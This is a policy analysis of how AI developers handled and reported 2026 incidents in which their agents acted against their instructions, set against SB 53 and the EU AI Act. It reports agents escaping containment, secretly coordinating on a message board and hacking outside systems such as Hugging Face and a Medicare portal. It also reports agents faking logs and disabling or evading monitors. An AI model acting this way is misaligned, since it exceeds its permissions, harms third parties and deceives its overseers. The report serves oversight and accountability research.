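The intrusion matches two of the three ways in which a model can create a catastrophic risk, because it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the models had evaded their developer's control. But it didn't injure 50 people or cause anything like $1 billion in damage. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, objected at the August 10 hearing that the law leaves "gaping holes" because a cyberattack could be very significant without reaching a billion dollars (CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

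Loss of control is the most natural description of what happened at Hugging Face, but that category requires an injury, and none has been reported. Bauer-Kahan described the category as needing a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Her committee's analysis of the bill gives no such minimum, and one bodily injury would be enough. The difference doesn't matter for Hugging Face, but the injury requirement excludes most computer intrusions, because a model can steal a company's data, destroy its records and shut down its website without physically hurting anyone.

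The deception category is harder to rule out because it requires no injury and there is evidence of deception. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the intrusion and found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans.

SB 53's exception for evaluations may not help OpenAI as much as press coverage suggests. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exception applies only to the deception category, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Kodama and Chen also read it as covering tests designed to draw out deception, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking.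 The company could reply that its models were bound to try to evade security monitoring, because it had switched off their safety filters and told them to hack, but a test can produce behaviour it was not designed to elicit.

The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the definition gives no baseline for the increase. The agents' ability to hide their activity and take over another company's servers within hours arguably shows that a much larger attack is possible. One could also argue that an internal prototype with its safeguards off reveals little about the risk from models in ordinary use. At the hearing, OpenAI's representative stressed that the test conditions did not reflect normal deployment. The developer makes this judgement first, and if it concludes that the risk has not materially increased, it files nothing and Cal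 OES has no report to review.

The Cal OES official's statement does not settle the matter either, because he spoke on August 10, before METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August. He may have had non-public information, but there was much less public evidence of deception then. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't address the deception category.

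SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models that aren't frontier models but doesn't require it, whatever the model did. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Its representative told the hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and asked whether lawmakers should lower the threshold, since less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

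Since the intrusion, several of the people involved have called for a stronger law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. While running for Congress, he later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, so nobody can test the claim. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has asked the state to strengthen it. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting the state's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards".

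### The same intrusion under EU law

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the intrusion. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

The most direct argument for a duty to report is that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious breach. Taking over a production server and stealing private code is a serious breach by any ordinary standard. There are also arguments under Article 3(49) itself. Servers and private code are arguably property, and the Act doesn't define how much harm is "serious". If the agents reached personal data, the intrusion might also have breached EU data-protection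 rules, which protect a fundamental right. OpenAI's representative told the California hearing that the company had found no evidence of "broad" access to Hugging Face customers' data, which doesn't rule out narrower access.

Fischer and Presta set out the contrary reading, that the intrusion arguably falls outside Article 3(49) because it killed or injured nobody, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, did not infringe fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, so it can't add cybersecurity breaches to a definition that omits them. OpenAI could make the same argument about the Code's five-day deadline, since a cybersecurity breach is the only event in the Code's list with no counterpart in Article 3(49).

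The contrary reading is closer to the words of the Act, but a company that relied on it would contradict both a code it had signed and the published view of the body that can fine it. A cautious company would report, and OpenAI has done so even when the argument that it had to was weaker. Hennis describes a report OpenAI filed about its agents taking over a dormant German wiki, an event that is hard to fit into any part of the definition.

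There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers unreleased models. According to The Next Web, the duties in Article 55 apply only once a provider has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI says the main driver of the intrusion was an internal research model it never released. If that reading is correct, a company could run its most capable model internally for months, with fewer safeguards than a public product would have, without having to report the model's actions to the AI Office.

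Andrš (2026) disagrees, arguing in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models a company uses only internally. OpenAI would also have difficulty relying on this gap because its statement, quoted by KQED, said the models involved included "GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model". If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI would still have had duties for that model, and Article 3(49) covers indirect as well as direct causes. California's law avoids this problem because it applies to models that a developer has trained or started to train, and it requires each report to state whether the incident involved internal use.

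Despite this uncertainty, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Both notices came before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so fear of a fine can't fully explain them. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had since asked both companies further questions about safety incidents.

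### How much of the silence the thresholds explain

There is no public count of the reports that developers have filed under SB 53. Cal OES runs a confidential online portal for them, which it describes on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first annual summary as due on January 1, 2027, and shows no filing yet. At the August hearing Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

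The January summary may not show how many incidents developers reported, because it will cover all the incidents Cal OES has reviewed, which can include reports from the public. A total of three could also come from three companies or from one. A total of zero would be more informative, because Cal OES has to review every report from a developer. It would mean that no developer had reported a critical safety incident that Cal OES had finished reviewing, but it would not show whether any had occurred.

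SB 53's narrow thresholds explain most of the apparent lack of reports in California about the AI intrusions that became public in 2026. Mission Local reported that the law also failed to cover the later cases involving Anthropic, Meta and the German website. These were unauthorised entries into computer systems, and three of the law's four categories require physical injury or a catastrophe. Leaving such events out is a serious weakness in a law meant to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to learn about AI risks before deciding on further rules, and argues that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

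Under the deception category, a developer may have to report a model that fakes its logs outside a test of deception, depending on the developer's own view of catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot check that view without access to the developer's records. Because of confidentiality, a developer may also have reported an incident without the public learning of it.

The thresholds also don't show how many incidents companies have kept to themselves. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment. By the end of November, the public also knew of cases at Meta and Google. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

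A narrow threshold may mean that a company had no duty to report an event, but it doesn't explain why the company chose to say nothing or to wait. SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from telling Cal OES about an event that falls short of the definition, or from promptly warning the company whose servers its models entered.

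## How warnings travelled inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion

A company can report an incident only if someone inside it recognises what has happened and tells the people who deal with authorities and victims. Outsiders rarely see this process, but OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, 2026, that describes several warnings its staff received before the Hugging Face intrusion and what they did about them.

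Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing communicated through an improvised message board, reached the internet without permission, and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The table lists each signal that reached OpenAI alongside the six steps from event to report: detection, recognition, escalation, judgement, timely notification and complete description.

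| Date | Signal | Last step reached | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Detection | Security leaders still don't know about the board on July 5 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity | Recognition, in part | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert follows the failure of a shared software service | Escalation, in part | Responders open a security incident; tests resume on July 7 |
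| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | Detection | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity involving internal credentials | Escalation | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Timely notification | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21 |

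Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the firm was working for OpenAI's lawyers. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research did not examine the reporting chain. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned repairs as out of scope. OpenAI had reasons to present itself well, so its embarrassing disclosures are probably more reliable than its flattering ones.

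### The late-May observation and the June 27 alert

OpenAI has not named the team that noticed the message board in late May or said whom the team told, if anyone. OpenAI's investigation later found that by then agents had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts, on May 26, although the company has no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion. Nothing suggests that the team knew about the use of those accounts, but investigating the forbidden internet access might have uncovered it.

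The June 27 alert got further. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, and established that agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run "was not required".

That advice is easier to understand because agents in ExploitGym are told to break into software, and OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off, so a security alert during a run could look like a normal part of the test. But the responders had found a message board between the agents, which was not part of the test. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation.

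It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the run. The word "advised" suggests that the on-call staff made a recommendation, but OpenAI does not say to whom. The researchers running the test, who had the most to lose from an interruption, may have received the advice and made the decision. If nobody received it, the on-call staff in effect made the decision themselves.

OpenAI has given this episode little prominence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers published the same day as the technical report, leaves the June 27 alert out of its 16-entry timeline. The technical report also omits the alert from the table of key events at its end, and it mentions the on-call decision in only one paragraph of the body. Journalists found that paragraph, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) included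 the decision in its account that day.

### The July 5 incident and the restart

Late on July 4, heavy agent activity made the shared software service unavailable. An alert the next day led responders to evidence that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, which develops the software, about the vulnerability the agents had exploited.

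Responders sent a notice outside the company about a day after an alert, which was quick for a response to a software vulnerability. The security industry has long-standing routines for such notices, and everyone involved presumably knew that JFrog should be told about a flaw in its product.

The same responders did not deal with the agents' communication. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Yet a team had seen the board in late May, and on-call responders had identified it eight days before. Rebuilding the service erased the board as a side effect, while these leaders were unaware of it.

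OpenAI believed at this point that it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covered a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC on July 8, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began on July 11.

Better escalation might not have prevented the intrusion. The agents used a different vulnerability in July, so halting the June run and fixing the known flaw would not have stopped them from using it. But someone who knew about the May observation, the June findings and the July compromise would have seen a pattern of agents working together to get around restrictions, which is a reason to delay a restart even after fixing one flaw. The delay since May was also harmful in itself, because the internal research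 model that drove most of the intrusion had been in training while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some similar behaviour.

### From the July 19 alert to public disclosure

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, four days after the worst of the attack, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. At that point, OpenAI did not suspect its own agents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists as one of the main findings that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

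At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool raised the alert that finally led OpenAI to the answer. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. The compromise of those internal systems got worse before responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

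Once OpenAI recognized what had happened, it acted quickly, informing Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. If the hypothetical 72-hour clause had required notice to Hugging Face, OpenAI would have met the deadline whether "discovery" meant the alert on July 19 or the connection on July 20. But about eight weeks had passed since the team's observation in late May, and a deadline that starts at discovery does not require a company to discover incidents sooner.

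The notice also came too late to help Hugging Face stop the attack, because Hugging Face had already detected and contained it on its own. By then, OpenAI could only tell Hugging Face who the attacker was and what the agents had taken, and Hugging Face already had a clue to the attacker's identity.

The sixth step, a complete description, took much longer. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary in its first public statement, on July 21, and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". It did not mention the late-May observation, the June 27 alert or the July 5 incident. OpenAI was one day into an investigation and may not yet have connected them. The public learned of the on-call decision 36 days after that statement.

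### Whether the early signals fitted the plan

OpenAI's explanation is that agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The July 5 response supports this. Responders had a category for a compromised server and dealt with it within a day, but no one was clearly responsible for the message board, which was arguably more important. The same gap appeared when OpenAI did not disclose its agents' activity on the German wiki. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that one reason OpenAI gave was that the activity "didn't amount to a security incident".

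The explanation works less well for the internet access. The team saw agents get access in runs where OpenAI had forbidden it, and no one needed a new category to recognize that the restriction had failed.

OpenAI's published clause also makes it harder to accept the argument that the events fit no incident category. OpenAI says its AI Safety Incident Response Plan has "a broad scope", and the process starts with *potential* incidents. Triage decides whether an ambiguous event counts as an incident, so an event that fits no category is a reason to begin triage. Between late May and July 19, warnings were available through three of the channels the clause lists: employees, automated monitoring and the press.

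It is unclear whether OpenAI broke its own clause. On June 27, staff investigated an alert, assessed it and made a recommendation. That roughly meets the clause, which requires escalation only "as appropriate". The late-May observation looks more like a breach, because there is no public sign that anyone triaged it. But OpenAI published the framework that same month, and the plan with the actual procedures remains internal, so outsiders can't tell whether staff ignored the procedures or followed procedures that were too weak.

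Whether OpenAI followed its framework has legal consequences, because SB 53 makes the framework enforceable. State investigators may be able to find out from messages and tickets from late May and June 27, which would show who knew about the board and which plan, if any, those people thought they were following. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the intrusion and that other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents.

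OpenAI has conceded part of the criticism, though its two August 26 accounts differ on how much. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the summary, it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. The second version is more convincing, because responders knew on June 27 that isolated agents were communicating but apparently had no rule requiring them to report such a finding to someone senior.

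### The revised escalation protocol

OpenAI promised to add a protocol for misalignment incidents to its existing response plan. It has four parts:

- Severity triggers will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and how the company responds at each level. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another company's security controls.
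- An escalation protocol will govern what happens after a monitor or an employee detects misaligned behaviour.
- Named owners will replace the looser arrangement of the existing plan, by specifying which security, safety and other teams must take part in a response.
- Decision rights will settle who can pause or end a run, isolate systems, approve a restart and coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate".

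These changes closely match the failures. The late-May observation would have met the triggers for boundaries and for coordination. Decision rights would have clarified who could overrule the on-call advice on June 27 and who had to approve the restart on July 7. The changes also make someone responsible for considering victims, though the phrase "where appropriate" lets the company decide that a warning is unnecessary.

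Much of this was still a plan in August. Under the heading "Changes made", OpenAI wrote that it "is developing" the triggers and "will identify" the teams.

OpenAI was further along with a separate rule for responding to automated alerts. It now has automated monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces a concern. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This reverses the default of June 27, when the run continued because on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. They had already confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe, which depends on the severity triggers.

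### Evidence since August

The clearest evidence that the new arrangements work is OpenAI's response to an escape in September, which it described in a post on October 29. A model in training had reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article on the same post. Forbidden internet access in late May had prompted no comparable response. However, the September escape is only one case, and OpenAI chose to publish it.

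OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its current monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of this test has been published. OpenAI had also written in August that it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitoring of the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Catching the incident that informed those improvements is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next one, which may look different. The replay also tests only whether an alert goes out, not how people respond to it, and people did receive and look into an alert on June 27.

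The main change for employees who notice something themselves came on September 16 with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can now flag a possible case. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, these reports go to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. Had this route existed in late May, the team that saw the message board could have used it to report what it saw.

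OpenAI's framework puts the least time pressure on cases that may affect outsiders. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable. An intrusion into another company would almost certainly be a complex case. These targets are for publication, and OpenAI could still warn a victim sooner.

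Later findings also raise doubts about detection. In October, Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI had found agents disabling alerts in an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. METR also found ways for agents to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

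By November, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). There is much less public evidence about the severity triggers, named owners and decision rights. The pause in September shows that someone at OpenAI could stop training after an alert, but not whether an on-call responder could do so over a research team's objection.

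## How AI developers notified outsiders in 2026

When a developer learns that its model has affected someone outside the company, it may have to notify the affected party, the authorities and the public. OpenAI notified Hugging Face of the intrusion about a day after the alert that led OpenAI to discover it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had by then announced the attack without knowing who was responsible. Most other notices in 2026 came weeks or months after the event, and outsiders often made the event public first.

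### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, ran the portal. Most of the dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's timeline of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

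| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| September 10, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| September 11, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email in a "daily sweep" of the inbox |
| September 14 | Staff begin checking whether the vulnerability is real |
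| September 15 | They confirm it |
| About September 19 | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies |
| September 22 | Officials hold a technical briefing with OpenAI |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

The email arrived 83 days after the break-in. A count of 84 days uses the US date for the break-in, June 18, and the Australian date for the email. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, which its staff found while reviewing billions of agent runs. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay.

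OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Services Australia after learning of the break-in, almost ten times as long as the hypothetical 72-hour clause would have allowed. The clause would have applied because the agent read non-public data without permission. The delay also left the portal exposed, because Services Australia did not know that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. OpenAI knew how to send such a warning quickly, since in July it had warned JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software within about a day of an alert.

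OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in late September that the company had not worked as fast as it would like. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that he said OpenAI had to find the relevant information in huge activity logs and then work with the affected organisations, and was prioritising by severity. This explains slow discovery better than it explains the 29 days. The September email was a preliminary notice that offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and OpenAI could have sent much the same message in August.

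OpenAI also chose a poor channel, an inbox where members of the public report weaknesses in Services Australia's systems, and presented its message as a notice of a "security vulnerability". The message did disclose that a model had read internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but the agency's staff handled it as a tip. They began by checking that the flaw existed, and on September 14 their security chief told other executives about "a potential vulnerability". Checking first is sensible when a stranger reports a flaw, but it wastes time when the sender's own agent has already used it.

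The government also lost days. Staff were supposed to check the inbox daily but didn't notice the email for about 35 hours, and then a weekend passed before they began validating it. The country's central cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after it arrived. According to the Associated Press's *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026), the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until a briefing on September 22, twelve days after OpenAI had offered one. About two weeks passed between the email and the public announcement, or about a seventh of the time since the break-in. Some of that delay was reasonable, since an agency should confirm and fix a flaw before making it public.

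Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and that the way it did so was also unacceptable. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". The harm seems to have been small. The government found no access to personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data as "not particularly sensitive". But OpenAI could have sent a warning without knowing this, and a company that ranks cases by severity before notifying anyone has to judge the harm without the victim's help.

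### Cases that outside researchers found

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. People had made only about 20 edits to it in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

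Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face intrusion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson responded that OpenAI's legal team had not discouraged an investigation. If "weeks" means at least two, the leaders already knew about the wiki when OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face intrusion on August 26.

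OpenAI explained that it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, whereas Hugging Face had gone through its ordinary process for security incidents. OpenAI added that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines, but accepted that an old wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any of the Code's categories.

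The distinction is fair for deciding whether OpenAI had to notify a regulator, but it is a weak reason for not telling the public. Agents had used someone else's website as a message board on a large scale, and OpenAI was dealing at the time with the consequences of agents coordinating on a different message board. Anyone assessing the Hugging Face intrusion would have wanted to know that it was not the only such case.

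On September 11, a week after the wiki report, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

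The researchers say there was an attempted break-in at RubyGems. If they are right, the registry's operators had good reason to want a warning, whether or not the attempt succeeded. If OpenAI's account is right, there was little to report to anyone.

OpenAI's own review then led to a wider set of notices. On September 25, it announced that it had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities, whose websites its agents might have affected. According to Metz and colleagues, the grounds for a notice were that the agents may have bypassed a security control, hampered a service's availability or otherwise negatively affected it. These grounds are much broader than the legal definitions of a serious or critical incident and do not require proof of harm.

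The announcement also covered US government websites, where OpenAI's agents had accessed public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, which relays a *New York Times* report, adds that one agent had used login credentials it found online to get the census information. OpenAI said that none of these events was a breach and that it had notified the agencies "in recent weeks". The invented clause would count using someone's credentials without permission as unauthorised entry, but would not require a report because the information was public.

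In *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, Huamani and Burke (2026) report that Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack of the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt, which failed, and the department found no sign of any effect on its systems. Transluce also found activity aimed at other federal agencies and at state websites, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. Because outsiders had to bring the activity to OpenAI's attention, the company could hardly have given prompt notice of it.

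### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic found its three cases by searching its own test logs after OpenAI's July 21 statement, and announced them within ten days of that statement. The Indian Express groups Anthropic with Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as companies that reported incidents months after the fact. Most of Anthropic's delay seems to have passed before anyone noticed the incidents, since the company published soon after its search. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through a similar retrospective search but took at least 29 days to notify the victim. OpenAI searched billions of runs, compared with Anthropic's roughly 141,000, but this difference explains the time needed to find a case better than the time needed to notify the victim.

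Google was slower to disclose publicly that Gemini had intruded into three companies during an outside lab's test, taking nearly two months, according to Fischer and Presta. The three companies may have been warned privately before then.

Tests by an outside lab also complicate reporting. The lab may see the intrusion first, while the developer knows the model and has the legal duties. Each could assume that the other will warn the victim. The invented clause would not resolve this, because its deadline starts when the developer discovers the event, and it does not require the lab to tell the developer anything.

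The table gathers the intervals. They measure different things, so they can't be ranked from best to worst.

| Case | Interval | From | To | First to make it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 10 days | Start of the intrusion | OpenAI's public statement | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 83 days | Break-in | Email to Services Australia | Australia's prime minister |
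| OpenAI, Medicare portal | At least 29 days | Internal record | Email to Services Australia | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Weeks | Leaders' knowledge | Researchers' report | Researchers |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | More than three months | Agents' activity | Researchers' report | Researchers |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Months | Intrusions | Anthropic's announcement | Anthropic |
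| Google, three companies | Nearly two months | Start of Google's wait | Google's disclosure | Google, after a newspaper's enquiry |
| Meta | Months | Incident | Meta's disclosure | Meta |
| OpenAI, disabled monitoring | 17 and 14 days | Incidents on October 3 and 6 | OpenAI's report | OpenAI |

Hugging Face, the Australian government and outside researchers made OpenAI's most serious cases public before the company did. They could do so because the agents had left traces on other people's systems or because OpenAI had notified someone who then spoke publicly. Outsiders have no comparable way to find an incident that stayed within a developer's own network, so the list is skewed towards events that were likely to become public anyway.

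### What OpenAI reported to the EU AI Office

OpenAI notified the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, about the Hugging Face intrusion. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed this on July 23, according to *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE. OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public, so it first made contact no later than July 21, two days after the alert in its own systems. The EU Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the provider becomes aware of it. OpenAI therefore met the deadline unless it counts as having been aware since the warnings of May and June.

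On September 18, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion but not of the German wiki incident. On September 8, Hennis had discussed a serious incident report from OpenAI, suggesting that the company may not have been required to file it. That report was therefore probably the one about Hugging Face. Since OpenAI did not report the wiki incident, that case is not evidence that the company reports more than it has to.

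A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv presented this as a breach of EU reporting rules, but OpenAI would have owed a report only if the agents had caused one of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident or seriously breached the registry's security. Neither account of the incident describes such an outcome. A harmless visit to a public registry is not a serious incident, and a failed attack is a near miss, which the Act does not require providers to report.

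Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since the company reported only what looks like its most serious case. That is plausible, and the definition is vague enough to allow it. The Commission had warned developers earlier in September to take incident reporting seriously.

Anthropic's position is less clear. It too briefed the Commission before going public, but an official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". A briefing can give a regulator the information it needs to act, but a formal report would have to describe the chain of events and the corrective measures, and would commit the company to updates.

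### The Tumbler Ridge account

The cases so far involve AI agents doing things their developers had not intended. A developer may also learn that a user seems to be planning violence, in which case the police are the authority to notify.

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account in Canada that its owner had used in connection with violence. OpenAI banned the account and considered referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but did not because the activity did not meet its threshold at the time, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported the earlier decision that month.

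Staff detected the account, understood why it was worrying and escalated it, but after discussing whether to report it, they decided not to. Their threshold required an imminent threat, which is hard to establish from conversations alone because someone can describe violence in detail for months without giving a date or a place.

OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had made its referral criteria more flexible and would have referred the account under the new ones. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The decision whether to refer the account was harder than it looks in hindsight. Under a lower threshold, the police also receive the names of many people who would never have hurt anyone and who have no chance to object. But OpenAI had written the threshold itself, and nobody outside the company could review how OpenAI applied it until after the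 killings.

### The disclosure rules of September 16

OpenAI published the framework it had promised after the wiki report on September 16. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The company had often waited until it could report several cases together, or had added them to the documentation for a new model.

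Under OpenAI's new rules, investigators establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether the incident affected anyone outside the company. They then assign the case to one of the three tracks. Two have targets of six and twelve business days, and the third, for complex cases such as those involving third parties, has no fixed date. The rules are voluntary and, according to Gulf News, do not oblige OpenAI to publish every unusual output. OpenAI also announced it was working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express.

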